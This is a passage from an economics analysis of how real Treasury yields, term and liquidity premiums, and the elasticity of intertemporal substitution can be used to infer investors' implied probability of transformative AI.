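where the h's are the yearly arrival rates from the eleventh year to the thirtieth. Take the model's no-AI yield of 2.8% at every maturity as a placeholder. It is 2.79% when continuously compounded, so the excess forward rate is 0.80 points, and the chance of arrival in those twenty years, if AI hasn't arrived before, is at least 15%. The ten-year yield exceeds the same placeholder by only 0.12 points, which implies about 1% by 2036. On these numbers investors would expect almost nothing for a decade and then a modest chance of transformative AI. Ordinary term premiums also make long yields higher than short ones, though, and would look the same.

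Forward rates show where a change in yields comes from. Between 4 August and 2 December, the ten-year zero-coupon yield rose by 0.50 percentage points and the thirty-year yield by 0.28, while the forward rate for years ten to thirty rose by only 0.17, from 3.42% to 3.59%. About 60% of the fall in the price of a dollar paid in 2056 therefore came from higher rates over the first ten years, up to 2036. Someone who looked only at the thirty-year yield might mistake the rise in near-term rates for investors growing more convinced of transformative AI in the 2040s.

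The separation is less clean when AI brings growth instead of extinction. Suppose there is a 20% chance of arrival in the first ten years, spread evenly, and no chance after that. With the 2023 inputs, the forward rate still rises by 0.34 points, because a boom that starts in 2034 keeps making people richer, and a dollar less valuable to them, after 2036. With m set to 0, that rise would be misread as a 6.5% chance of AI arriving between 2036 and 2056. Finding the early arrival rate from the ten-year yield first, then holding it fixed while solving for the later rate, avoids this error.

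Another distortion works in the opposite direction. Gürkaynak and colleagues found that the real forward rate turned down sharply at long maturities on a sample day in 2005, most likely because of convexity. If the yield on a thirty-year zero-coupon bond falls by one point, its price rises by 35%, but if the yield rises by one point, the price falls by only 26%. Investors who expect yields to fluctuate value this asymmetry and accept a lower yield to get it. This lowers forward rates for distant years and could hide some of AI's effect on them.

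### What no bond can show

A thirty-year bond bought in December 2026 pays in December 2056. In the formula, an investor who is certain that transformative AI will arrive in 2060 would pay the same price for this bond as one who is certain it will never arrive. A low yield on the bond is therefore compatible with any belief about whether transformative AI will arrive in the 2060s.

A bond's yield also rises little in response to AI expected late in the bond's life, unless that AI is fatal. With the 2023 inputs, a 20% chance of AI raises the ten-year yield by two percentage points if it falls entirely in the first year, but by only 0.7 points if it falls entirely in the tenth. Nearly half of that 0.7 comes from the 15% of cases in which humanity dies out. The ten-year yield is therefore a poor guide to whether investors expect an AI boom in 2035 or 2036. The thirty-year yield is a better one,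 since such a boom would have lasted two decades by 2056, but it also reflects everything else investors expect between 2036 and 2056.

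## Estimate the yield there would be without transformative AI

The inversion formula uses only the excess yield, which is the observed yield minus the no-AI yield. An error in the no-AI yield therefore shifts the probability as much as an equal error in the observed yield, and it is much easier to make. We can look up the observed yield, which on 2 December was 3.36% (continuously compounded) for a single payment in thirty years. The no-AI yield is the yield there would be if investors gave transformative AI no chance. We can't observe it, but we can estimate it from the Ramsey rule, from economists' estimates of the natural rate of interest, or from the yield on a past date when investors presumably ignored AI.

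### From the Ramsey rule

With growth of 1.8% and the other 2023 inputs, the Ramsey rule gives a yield of 2.8%, 1.2 points above the market yield at the time. Chow and colleagues replied that the difference between the model's yields with and without AI matters more than the level of either. If households also save as a precaution against bad luck, both yields are lower, but the three-point gap produced by Cotra's dates stays roughly the same.

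Their later paper gives this some theoretical support. In one model that Chow and colleagues review there, households can't insure themselves against losing income, so they save more, and the rule becomes

r = ρ + g ÷ σ − γ

where γ measures the risk facing the household that most wants to save. That risk lowers the yield by the same amount whether growth is 2% or 30%. (If people's income risk rises and falls with the economy, the response to growth changes too.)

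To work backwards from a yield, we also need a value for γ. We could choose the value that makes the model match the market yield on some date, which is 1.2 points for the end of 2022, but this assumes that investors gave transformative AI no chance on that date. It also makes the no-AI yield equal to the market yield on that date, 1.6%, so the Ramsey rule adds no information beyond that past yield.

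Without the correction, the result depends heavily on the growth forecast. If investors expected growth of 1% a year instead of 1.8%, the no-AI yield would be 2.0%, and the lowest probability that fits the December yield would rise from 16% to 34%. Nobody can confidently forecast thirty years of growth to within 0.8 points.

### From the natural rate of interest

The natural rate is the short-term real interest rate that neither speeds up the economy nor slows it down. Economists estimate it from how inflation, output and interest rates move together, from bond prices, or from surveys of forecasters. *Tips from TIPS* (Kim, Walsh and Wei, 2019) compared several estimates, which ranged from 0.5% to 2%. *Why have far-forward nominal Treasury rates increased so much* (Covitz and Engstrom, February 2026) compared three. The best-known, by Holston, Laubach and Williams, was at the bottom of its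 historical range, while a survey measure and a statistical trend had drifted up since the pandemic.

If we used 0.5% or 2% directly as the no-AI yield, the lowest probability that fits the December yield would be 58% or 34%. Both are too high, because the natural rate is a short-term rate and a thirty-year yield includes other things. Kim and colleagues break an inflation-indexed yield into three parts:

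TIPS yield = average expected short-term real rate + real term premium + TIPS liquidity premium

Leaving out the two premiums amounts to treating them as a response to AI.

Expectations about AI may also affect some estimates of the natural rate. Christensen and Rudebusch (2017) estimated it from TIPS prices, after removing both premiums, and concluded that it had fallen by about two percentage points and was unlikely to rise quickly. Yields have since risen a lot. If we repeated their method today and found a higher rate, we couldn't tell whether the ordinary natural rate had risen or investors had started to expect transformative AI. An estimate that uses only current inflation and output is safer here because it should pick up little of an AI boom that investors expect in 2045, though it will pick up today's spending on data centres.

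### The term premium

Someone with money to lend for thirty years can buy a thirty-year bond or lend for a few months at a time. The term premium is the extra yearly return investors want for choosing the long bond. They want it mainly because the bond's price changes whenever interest rates do, and they may have to sell after it has fallen.

The size of the premium depends on when the swings happen. In a recession caused by weak demand, inflation falls, the Federal Reserve cuts rates and long bonds gain value just when people need money, so investors accept a small premium. In a recession caused by an oil shock, inflation rises, the Fed may raise rates, and bonds lose value while people lose their jobs. Covitz and Engstrom think investors now worry more about the second kind of recession, and about the sustainability of the federal debt. They estimate the premium in the interest rate for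 lending nine to ten years ahead has risen by about two percentage points in the past few years.

Nobody can observe the term premium directly. D'Amico, Kim and Wei, whose model Kim and colleagues updated, estimate it roughly as follows:

1. Assume that yields at all maturities move with a few hidden factors, and that no combination of bonds offers a riskless profit.
2. Estimate from past data how the factors drift and return to their averages. The data are yields on ordinary and inflation-indexed bonds, consumer prices, and surveys of forecasters.
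3. Use the estimates to forecast the short-term real rate, and average the forecast over the bond's life.
4. Subtract this average from the bond's real yield. The remainder is the term premium. A separate factor, which affects only TIPS, helps to capture the liquidity premium.

The second step is the weak one. Interest rates take years to drift from one level to another, so even forty years of data contain few such drifts. A model fitted to those data can easily imply that rates return to average within a few years. Its long-run forecast then hardly moves, and it attributes nearly every change in long yields to the term premium. Kim and colleagues suspect that a model by Abrahams and co-authors has a similar problem, and they use the surveys to guard against it in their own model. In 2019, the Abrahams model forecast a short-term real rate near zero five to ten years ahead. The model of Christensen,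 Lopez and Rudebusch, which ignores the lower liquidity of TIPS and leaves out data from their early years, forecast 1.4%.

The models still disagree about the term premium. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Treasury Yield Premiums*, the ordinary ten-year yield on 19 November was 5.04%, of which 3.72% was the average short-term rate that investors expected and 1.31 points was term premium. *Term funding premium*, by Ramaswamy, Searls and colleagues, reports that the model of Adrian, Crump and Moench gave a ten-year premium of about 0.6 points in June. The San Francisco figure rose by only 0.2 points in a year, so most of the gap probably comes from the models rather than the difference in dates. Both figures include any premium for inflation risk, which Covitz and Engstrom put at about zero, so the real term premium at ten years is perhaps 0.6 to 1.3 points. It is probably larger at thirty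 years, but these models don't go beyond ten.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that part of the premium compensates lenders for tying up their money, not for the risk of rate changes. Two-year Treasury notes whose interest resets along with short-term rates carry almost no rate risk, yet they persistently pay more than a series of short-term bills. An investor can turn a ten-year Treasury into a similar floating-rate loan by swapping its fixed interest payments for floating ones. In June, doing so earned about 0.4 points more than the overnight rate, which is two thirds of the 0.6-point premium.

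### The liquidity premium on TIPS

TIPS are harder to sell quickly than ordinary Treasuries, so investors want extra yield to hold them. Kim and colleagues found that this premium was high when the Treasury first issued TIPS and surged again in the 2008–2009 financial crisis, when investors rushed into ordinary Treasuries. Andreasen, Christensen and Riddell (2020), in *The TIPS Liquidity Premium*, build a model to measure the premium.

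Chow and colleagues judge that such wedges are "plausibly not too large" and perhaps stable enough not to disturb long-run comparisons. That is reasonable for their purpose, which was to test whether growth and real rates move together over decades. Inferring a probability from a yield is more sensitive to these wedges. Failing to subtract a liquidity premium of just 0.3 points would raise the thirty-year probability by as much as nine percentage points.

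### How much the premiums matter

If one percentage point of the thirty-year yield is ordinary term premium rather than a response to AI, the lowest probability of transformative AI consistent with that yield falls by up to 26 percentage points.

The table shows the lowest probability of transformative AI within thirty years that is consistent with the 2 December yield, for different short-term rates without transformative AI and different combined term and liquidity premiums.

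| Expected short-term real rate without AI | No premiums | 0.5 points | 1 point | 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 58% | 51% | 43% | 34% |
| 1% | 51% | 43% | 34% | 23% |
| 1.5% | 43% | 34% | 23% | 10% |
| 2% | 34% | 23% | 10% | below 0 |

The first column is unrealistic, since the term premium is above zero in every current model. With the 2019 range for the natural rate and a premium between 0.6 and 1.3 points, the lowest probability lies between 2% and 49%. We therefore can't use natural-rate estimates to determine whether investors see a low or a middling chance of transformative AI.

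These estimates are more informative about high probabilities. With m at 0.1, a 75% chance of transformative AI would require a no-AI yield of about −0.4%. The market yield was that low only around November 2021, during the pandemic, and no natural-rate estimate in the 2019 comparison is close to that level. Anyone who thinks investors put the probability at 75% has to argue either that the no-AI yield has fallen sharply or that m is much higher than 0.1.

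### Double counting

Subtracting the expected rate and term premium of one of these models from today's yield always gives an excess yield of zero, because the two parts add up to the yield by construction. The San Francisco Fed even includes its model's unexplained residual in the term premium to make the sum exact.

The deeper problem is that a statistical term premium may already include the compensation for AI that we are trying to measure. Suppose the short-term real rate is 1.5% and the ordinary premium on a thirty-year bond is 0.5 points. Suppose also that investors see no chance of transformative AI before 2036, and after that a 2% chance every year that it arrives and kills everyone. This adds 1.35 points to the thirty-year yield, bringing it to 3.35%, almost exactly its level on 2 December. Past interest rates don't reflect this danger, so a statistical model would still forecast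 a short-term rate of 1.5% and would count the other 1.85 points as term premium. Someone who subtracted that premium would conclude that investors saw no chance of transformative AI, when they saw a 33% chance of it before the bond matured.

Expectations of transformative AI could explain part of the two-point rise in the real premium that Covitz and Engstrom found. They calculate the premium by subtracting expected inflation, inflation risk and the expected real rate from the forward rate, and they consider supply shocks and debt as explanations for the rise, but not AI. If AI did explain all of it, investors would be pricing in an arrival rate of at least 2% a year in the mid-2030s, which is close to Cotra's forecast. Supply shocks and debt are more ordinary explanations and probably account for much of the rise, but the method can't show how much.

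One way to limit the problem is to subtract only premiums that we can measure without forecasting interest rates, such as the charge for tying up money. The swap has the same long fixed payments as the bond, so an expected jump in interest rates should affect both and largely cancel out of the spread. Ramaswamy and colleagues model the charge as proportional to how sensitive a bond's price is to its yield. A thirty-year Treasury is about twice as sensitive as a ten-year one, so a charge of 0.4 points at ten years suggests roughly 0.8 at thirty. If the same charge applies to TIPS and the short-term rate is 1.5%, subtracting it lowers the minimum probability from 43% to 27%. Another approach is to use a term premium from years when investors presumably ignored AI, which is close to using the whole yield from those years.

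### From a past date

If we use an old market yield as the no-AI yield, we don't have to estimate the natural rate or either premium, and whatever hasn't changed since then cancels out. The date has to be early enough that investors were ignoring AI, but recent enough that little else has changed. The end of 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT, is an obvious choice. The ten-year and thirty-year real yields were both about 1.6% then, so the curve was flat and par yields were close to zero-coupon yields.

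But yields can move a long way in a short time for reasons other than AI. The thirty-year yield rose by about two points during 2022, from −0.4%. Chow and colleagues thought that inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more plausible causes than AI. They were probably right, but that means the no-AI yield itself rose by about that much. Someone who had used the start of 2022 as the baseline would have read the rise as a 45% chance of transformative AI. The estimate also depends on the baseline if we go further back. Using the 2.16% yield of early 2010 implies a probability of a little under 30% today, while using the yield at the end of 2022 implies 41%.

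### Why long yields rose in 2026

The past-date method credits AI with every change since the baseline, so it matters what else has pushed yields up. Analysts have offered several reasons for the rise in 2026:

- **Inflation.** CoBank (2026) traces the start of the rise to the Iran war, which broke out in late February. By September consumer prices were 3.7% higher than a year earlier on the Fed's preferred measure, according to LPL Financial (2026). But investors' long-run inflation expectations barely moved. Tom Lawler, a housing economist, compared ordinary and indexed yields, and EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) reports that the gap was only slightly wider in mid-October than at the end of 2025. If inflation raised real yields, it probably did so by changing what investors expected of the Fed.
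- **Fed policy.** Karoui, in *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield*, attributes 0.38 of the 0.51-point rise in ten-year yields between late February and late May to expected short-term rates, using the San Francisco Fed's model. In November, a surprisingly high inflation report and hawkish comments from Fed officials came in the same week as a 0.4-point jump in mortgage bond yields, Lawler notes in McBride's *Lawler: This Year's Rise in Interest Rates is the "Real Deal"* (2026). The ten-year real yield jumped at the same time.
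- **Deficits.** A Federal Reserve working paper, *The Causal Effect of Debt on Interest Rates* (2026), finds that one more percentage point of expected debt relative to GDP adds 0.01 to 0.02 points to the natural rate and 0.02 to 0.03 to the ten-year term premium.
- **Borrowing to build data centres.** Technology companies had raised $250 billion in debt markets by early June, according to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026). Ramaswamy estimates there that AI-related borrowing adds about 15% as much long-term interest-rate risk to the market as the Treasury's own borrowing does.
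- **Less saving worldwide.** Oxford Economics argues that the excess global saving that held yields down for decades has passed its peak. Baig (2026), in *The Cure for Higher Yields May Be Higher Yields*, notes that yields reached new highs across the G7 in September, so causes specific to the United States can't be the whole story.

Expected Fed policy explains much of the rise in ten-year yields but less of the rise in thirty-year ones. If investors expect short-term rates to be a percentage point higher for three years, the thirty-year yield rises by only 0.1 points. In Lawler's comparison, two models attribute nearly all of this year's rise in ten-year yields to expected short-term rates, while a third, by Kim and Wright, attributes almost half to the term premium. Rai (2026), in *Bond Yields*, thinks expectations for short-term rates in the long run have changed little, which fits a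 few years of tight policy better than an AI boom in the 2040s.

Together, the two effects raise yields by 0.03 to 0.05 percentage points for each percentage point of debt relative to GDP. If deficits have led investors to expect debt to be ten points of GDP higher than they expected in 2022, that explains 0.3 to 0.5 points of the rise in yields. To explain all of it, they would have to expect debt to be 35 to 60 points higher. These figures assume that debt affects thirty-year yields about as much as ten-year yields.

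Borrowing for data centres is the hardest cause to classify. If firms would build them even without expecting transformative AI, because today's AI products make money, the effect belongs in the no-AI yield. If they are building because they expect AI to automate most of the economy, the effect is part of what we want to measure. The effect may be small either way. Karoui finds that heavy borrowing has mostly raised the yields on the technology companies' own long-term bonds, and MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) argues that these bonds compete less directly with Treasuries as they become less like them. However, Lawler notes that expected real rates began to rise at about the time AI borrowing surged.

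### If AI explained the whole rise since 2022

The continuously compounded thirty-year yield has risen 1.77 percentage points since the end of 2022. The table shows the probability of transformative AI within thirty years if AI explains all or part of that rise.

| Share of the rise due to AI | Lowest probability | Probability with m at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41% | 46% |
| Half | 23% | 26% |
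| A quarter | 12% | 14% |

The ten-year yield rose by 1.3 points over the same period. If AI explained the whole rise, investors would see at least a 12% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2036, or 17% using the ten-year m of 0.28.

The 46% estimate is probably too high because the rise in yields had many other causes, but it isn't a strict upper limit. If investors already saw a 10% chance of transformative AI at the end of 2022, the no-AI yield then was about 1.3%, and attributing the whole rise to AI would give a probability of 52% today.

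## Choose the elasticity of intertemporal substitution

If AI explains the whole rise in yields since 2022, the implied probability is 46% with m at 0.1. That m assumes an EIS of 1, as in the 2023 calibration, but other economists use values from 0.2 to 2. A higher EIS raises the implied probability in two ways. It lowers the no-AI yield, if we calculate that yield from ordinary growth, and it raises m, because an extra dollar loses less of its value to people whom AI has made richer.

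### What economists have estimated

Most studies estimate the EIS by regressing consumption growth on the real return. Under the Ramsey rule, the slope is σ.

*Publication Bias in Measuring Intertemporal Substitution* (Havranek, 2013) collected 2,735 estimates from 169 published studies, which average 0.5. In the 33 studies from the five leading general economics journals, the average is 0.9, which looks like good support for an EIS of 1.

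Havranek argues that selective reporting inflates these averages. A negative EIS makes no sense in theory, so a researcher who finds one will probably try another method, but a researcher whose estimate is too high by the same amount has no such reason to doubt it. His test compares each estimate with its standard error. If researchers reported all their estimates, the two would be unrelated, because noisy studies would err in both directions. Instead, noisier studies report higher estimates, by about two standard errors, roughly what a result needs to count as statistically significant. He estimates researchers may have left as many as three quarters of their negative estimates unpublished.

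After he corrects for this, the EIS is about zero in studies of national data, 0.2 in studies of households, and 0.3 to 0.4 for households that own financial assets. The figure for asset owners matters most here because they buy bonds. His preferred value is one third, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 0.8 once he allows for differences in method, and he considers any value above 0.8 inconsistent with most of the evidence. In the journal version, *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*, Havranek (2015) adds that reporting bias affects the estimates more than any choice of method except whether to use household or national data. He concedes that any mistake common to all the studies would also affect his figure.

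The EIS also seems to vary between groups of people. Havranek, Horvath and colleagues (2013), in *Cross-Country Heterogeneity in Intertemporal Substitution*, sorted the same estimates by country and found higher values in rich countries and in countries where more people own shares.

Best and co-authors (2020), whom Chow and colleagues cite, used British mortgages to estimate an even lower EIS of 0.1. Lenders charge a higher rate on the whole loan once it exceeds certain fractions of the house's value, so a borrower near one of these thresholds can get a lower rate by spending less now and making a larger deposit. Best and co-authors estimated the EIS from the number of borrowers who do this.

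By contrast, Chow and colleagues' own regressions suggest an EIS of about 1.9. They estimated how real interest rates differed or changed with ten-year growth forecasts from a survey of professional forecasters in 89 countries. Under the Ramsey rule, an extra point of expected growth raises the rate by 1 ÷ σ points. Their estimates of that effect range from 0.2 to 1 and average 0.53, which gives the EIS of about 1.9. They put little weight on the exact number. Changes in the forecasts explain at most a tenth of the variation in rate changes, and any error in measuring expected growth would shrink the estimated effect and so exaggerate the EIS.

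In theory, the mortgage study and the cross-country regressions measure the same parameter, yet their estimates differ by a factor of nearly twenty. The regressions come closer to measuring the input to the inversion formula, which is how much yields move when growth prospects change. But the household evidence is more extensive, and Havranek's correction is hard to dismiss.

Economists who model share prices usually set the EIS above 1. Bansal and Yaron (2004) used 1.5 and Barro (2009) used 2, according to Havranek's list of calibrations. If the EIS is below 1, news of faster growth raises interest rates by more than it raises expected dividend growth, so share prices fall. (Chow and colleagues' draft reverses this condition in one sentence, though the example that follows is right.) Models that explain high share prices by good growth prospects therefore need a high EIS, but this is only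 weak evidence that investors have one. But Barro also cites a study by Gruber, which compares people who pay different tax rates on capital income.

It seems reasonable to try values of 0.5, 1 and 2, though the best-known survey of the evidence favours a value below all three.

### What the EIS does to the no-AI yield

Suppose the thirty-year yield is 3.0%, time preference is 1%, ordinary growth is 1.8% and m is 0. (Yields in this section are continuously compounded.) The table shows the no-AI yield from the Ramsey rule and the lowest probability of transformative AI within thirty years. The last column repeats the calculation with the 3.36% yield of 2 December 2026.

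| EIS | No-AI yield | Lowest probability at 3.0% | Lowest probability at 3.36% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9% | 28% | 36% |
| 1.5 | 2.2% | 21% | 30% |
| 1 | 2.8% | 6% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 4.6% | no solution | no solution |
| 0.33 | 6.4% | no solution | no solution |

Investors must assign transformative AI a probability of at least 28% if the EIS is 2, but this minimum falls to 6% if the EIS is 1. The difference arises entirely because the lower EIS raises the bond's no-AI yield by 0.9 percentage points, which, compounded over thirty years, lowers its no-AI price by about 24%.

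At an EIS of 0.5, the formula returns a probability of minus 60%. If investors had ruled out transformative AI, the model would predict a yield of 4.6%, but the actual yield is only 3.0%. Adding a chance of explosive growth or extinction raises the predicted yield further. No probability fits, so the yield must be low for some reason that the model leaves out, and the negative result doesn't show that investors have ruled out transformative AI.

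Economists call this problem the risk-free rate puzzle, and they knew about it long before anyone applied the model to AI. If people strongly prefer smooth consumption and expect to be richer later, they should try to borrow against their future income, which would push interest rates well above observed levels. To get a 3.0% yield with an EIS of 0.5, we would have to set time preference to about −0.6%, meaning that people would rather have goods later than now.

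No matter how high the EIS is, the Ramsey rule can't give a no-AI yield below the 1% that comes from time preference, but the actual thirty-year yield was negative in November 2021. It is therefore better to take the no-AI yield from a past market yield or from estimates of the natural rate and the premiums, and to use the Ramsey rule only for the effect of AI.

The EIS still matters a little when the baseline comes from a past date, because investors may have changed their forecasts of ordinary growth since then. To explain the whole 1.77-point rise in the thirty-year yield since the end of 2022, they would have to expect annual growth to be 3.5 points higher if the EIS is 2, 1.8 points higher if it is 1, and 0.6 points higher if it is one third. Even 0.6 points is a large upgrade to sustain for thirty years. Acemoglu (2024) estimates that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7% in total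 over ten years. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts that estimate at the low end of current forecasts. But if the EIS is low, fairly ordinary optimism about AI could explain a good part of the rise in yields without any expectation of 30% growth.

### What it does to a dollar after explosive growth

If we hold the no-AI yield fixed, the EIS affects only m. After twenty years of 30% growth, an extra dollar is worth 9 cents to people if the EIS is 2, 0.8 cents if it is 1, and less than a hundredth of a cent if it is 0.5.

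These values differ by a factor of more than a thousand, but they hardly change the bond's price. If there is a 30% chance of such a boom, going from 0.8 cents to 9 cents raises the price by about 2.5% of what it would be without AI. Nearly all of the bond's value comes from futures in which AI hasn't arrived, and the EIS has no further effect in those futures.

Suppose a thirty-year bond has a one-point excess yield, transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in every year, and 15% of arrivals end in extinction. An EIS of 0.5 gives an m of 0.04 and a probability of 27%. An EIS of 1 gives 0.10 and 29%, and an EIS of 2 gives 0.21 and 33%. Even an EIS of 5, the top of the range that Chow and colleagues' regressions imply, gives a probability of only 46%.

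The thirty-year yield varies much less with the EIS than the real rate does in the Ramsey rule. Under 30% growth, the rule gives a real rate of 16% at an EIS of 2 and 151% at 0.2, but those rates apply to growth that is certain and has already begun. When AI may not arrive at all, the bond keeps its full value in the futures without it, which limits how far the yield can rise. Under Cotra's dates, there is a 36.5% chance that AI has not arrived within thirty years, so the price can't fall below 36.5% of its no-AI level, and the yield can't rise by more than 3.4 points. It rises by 2.4 points at an EIS of 2, 2.9 at 1 and 3.2 at 0.5.

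The exact speed of explosive growth matters little for the same reason. At an EIS of 1, the implied probability would be 27% instead of 29% if growth after AI were 100% a year, and 31% if growth were 20%.

All these figures depend on the assumption that an EIS estimated from growth of a few percent a year still applies to people who have become a hundred times richer. In their original post, Chow and colleagues warn that the linear relationship between growth and real rates assumed in a simple regression may not hold for a change this large. New goods that keep money valuable would have the same effect on m as an EIS far higher than any study suggests.

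### When AI brings 5% or 10% growth

Investors may expect AI to speed up growth without making it explosive. When the Centre for Macroeconomics asked European economists in 2023 how AI would affect global growth over the next decade, 64% chose an increase to 4–6%, though many of them commented that they expected a smaller increase. Wachter and Wachter infer expected long-run growth of about 7% a year from technology firms' spending on data centres, and in Maresca's model on Marginal Revolution, growth rises to 11%.

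None of these futures meets the 30% threshold for explosive growth, but we can still put them into the formula. P is then the probability of a milder boom or extinction. The table keeps the one-point excess yield, the even spread of arrival dates and the 15% share of extinctions.

| Growth after AI | EIS 0.5 | EIS 1 | EIS 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27% | 29% | 33% |
| 10% | 31% | 38% | 51% |
| 7% | 35% | 45% | 63% |
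| 5% | 41% | 57% | 80% |

The EIS now makes a large difference. Fifteen years of 7% growth leaves people about twice as rich as they would otherwise have been. Compared with a dollar without the boom, an extra dollar is then worth 22 cents if the EIS is 0.5, 47 cents if it is 1 and 69 cents if it is 2. In the last case the boom reduces the bond's value by less than a third, so it can explain the yield only if investors think it very likely.

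If AI always went well and brought 5% growth, an EIS of 2 would imply a probability above 100%, so the bottom right figure is possible only because the calculation includes extinction. Extinction accounts for nearly half of the excess yield in that cell, although it happens in only 15% of AI arrivals.

Wachter and Wachter's model, which sets the EIS to 1, shows how the same arithmetic works when growth comes in bursts. After 2030, there is a 4% chance every year of a boom that multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. Once AI makes up nearly all of the economy, each boom raises consumption by 93% in their calculation, so a dollar is worth 52 cents afterwards. The safe interest rate should then rise by about 4% × (1 − 0.52), or 1.9 points, and in the version of their model with the simplest preferences it rises from 3.90% to 5.85%. Redoing the sum with an EIS of 2 gives a rise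 of only 1.1 points, and an EIS of 0.5 gives 3.0. (Their headline figure is about half a point, because they assume that people dislike risk more than the simplest preferences imply.)

The EIS also matters for growth but not for extinction when Andrews and Farboodi translate changes in yields into changes in beliefs. They calculate that the average fall in yields around a major AI model release corresponds to a fall of 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly growth, or of 0.098 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance. The growth figure assumes an EIS of 0.5 and would double if the EIS were 1. The figure for extreme outcomes would stay the same, because a dollar is worthless after such an outcome whatever the EIS.

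### How much the choice matters for the yields of late 2026

Suppose again that AI explains the entire rise since the end of 2022, which gives an excess yield of 1.77 points. If investors expect explosive growth, the probability is 43% at an EIS of 0.5, 46% at 1 and 52% at 2. All three are middling, and the EIS adds much less uncertainty than the no-AI yield does. If investors expect 7% growth instead, the probabilities at the same EIS values are 55%, 72% and just over 100%.

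The EIS barely matters for a long bond if we take the no-AI yield from the market and AI brings either extinction or growth of around 30%. It is decisive if we calculate the no-AI yield from the Ramsey rule, or if the boom is mild. It also matters more for shorter bonds, because even explosive growth has less time to make people rich before the bond matures. With an excess yield of one percentage point and 30% growth, raising the EIS from 0.5 to 2 increases the thirty-year probability by about a fifth, from 27% to 33%, but the ten-year probability by more than half, from 11% to 18%.

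## Allow for risk and for futures worse than today

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that transformative AI would either make people much richer or kill them. Investors may also fear that people will survive AI but end up poorer than they would have been without it, or they may be less certain about the future. Either worry makes safe bonds more attractive and pushes their yields down, so a calculation that ignores these worries underestimates the probability of transformative AI.

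### Why bad futures count for most

An extra dollar is worth more to people when they are poorer, so a bad future can cancel out the effect of an equally likely good one on the bond's price. Suppose AI has an even chance of making people twice as rich in thirty years as they would otherwise have been, and an even chance of making them a third poorer. On average they will be a third richer, which raises expected growth from 1.8% a year to 2.8%. With an EIS of 1, an extra dollar in the good future is worth half as much as it would have been without AI, and in the bad future one and a half times as much. These average out to its value without AI, so the bond's price and yield don't change.

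Three quarters of the bond's value now comes from the bad future, although that future is no more likely than the good one. Chow and colleagues make the same point when they say the yield reflects expected growth over the "risk-neutral measure", the set of probabilities economists get by weighting each future by what a dollar is worth in it. Here those probabilities are 25% for the good future and 75% for the bad one.

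People in this example's bad future are still 14% richer than today. To pull yields down, a future only has to be worse than the one investors would have expected without AI.

The result is sensitive to the EIS. If the EIS is 0.5, the dollar is worth 2.25 times as much in the bad future and a quarter as much in the good one, and the yield falls by 0.7 percentage points. If it is 2, the yield rises by 0.1 points.

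### The variance term

Economists call the extra saving that people do because the future is uncertain precautionary saving. Chow and colleagues give a version of the Ramsey rule that includes it, for the case where growth follows a bell curve:

r = ρ + g ÷ σ − Var ÷ (2σ²)

Here g is the average continuously compounded growth rate, and Var is the variance of growth (the standard deviation squared). Because the EIS is squared in the last term, a low EIS magnifies the effect of uncertainty more than the effect of growth.

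Ordinary ups and downs in growth usually have little effect. If growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the last term is 0.02 points at an EIS of 1 and 0.5 points at an EIS of 0.2. To cancel a one-point rise in expected growth at an EIS of 1, the standard deviation would have to reach 14 points, which would mean a depression or an extreme boom every few years.

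Much less uncertainty is needed to cancel the one-point rise if people are unsure about the growth rate for the whole thirty years. Good and bad years then no longer offset each other, and the variance of total growth rises with the square of time. A standard deviation of 2.6 points in the thirty-year average growth rate is enough. Uncertainty about AI is probably of this kind, because nobody knows whether AI will change growth a little or a lot.

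Andrews and Farboodi find that changes in uncertainty explain very little of the fall in yields around AI model releases. However, their calculation assumes that uncertainty follows a bell curve in every period, so it is less informative about rare, lopsided risks such as a sudden boom or a collapse.

### Separating risk aversion from the EIS

In the simplest model, one number describes two attitudes. A person with an EIS of one third, who dislikes uneven consumption over time, must also have a risk aversion of 3, a fairly strong dislike of uncertainty at any one date. There's no obvious reason the two should go together, since someone might hate gambling but happily live cheaply for ten years to retire early.

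Recursive preferences, which economists usually take from Epstein and Zin (1989), have separate numbers for risk aversion and the EIS. The person first reduces the uncertain future to a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that would be just as good. For an even chance of living on $50,000 or $100,000 a year, the certainty equivalent is about $70,700 at a risk aversion of 1, $63,200 at 3 and $57,100 at 6. The person then weighs that sure amount against consumption today, using the EIS.

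With an EIS of 1 and bell-curve uncertainty, the interest rate becomes

r = ρ + g − (a − ½) × Var

where a is risk aversion. Growth now has the same effect on the rate whatever a is. With ordinary preferences and a risk aversion of 3, by contrast, growth would count three times over.

Recursive preferences help with the risk-free rate puzzle. With growth of 2.5%, time preference of 2%, risk aversion of 6 and some risk of ordinary disasters, standard preferences would give a safe interest rate of about 11%, while recursive preferences with an EIS of 1 give 3.1%.

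Chow and colleagues argue that their conclusions still hold under recursive preferences. They cite work by Flynn, Schmidt and Toda showing that the link between growth and interest rates still depends on the EIS, and they note that the effect of extinction risk doesn't change. Their argument is right when people are certain that growth will rise. But when a boom is uncertain, risk aversion matters a great deal, because the boom is itself a risk.

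### A boom inferred from AI investment

Wachter and Wachter show how much. They first estimate how large a productivity boom would justify what technology companies are spending on AI, and then work out what further booms would do to interest rates. The steps are:

1. **The size of a boom.** Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022. If this only replaced worn-out equipment, and a quarter of it wears out each year, they owned $620 billion of it. Their actual and projected investment for 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion. In the model, firms want capital in proportion to productivity, so spending on that scale breaks even only if productivity in the AI sector has risen by a factor of about 2.7.
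2. **The next few years.** They assume even odds of another boom of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. AI then makes up 8%, 19% or 39% of the economy, depending on whether none, one or both of these booms happen.
3. **The long run.** The dividend yield on the S&P 500 was 1.06% in May 2026. If investors want a real return of about 8% on shares, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. A 4% yearly chance of a boom that multiplies productivity by 2.7 gives growth of 6.8%.

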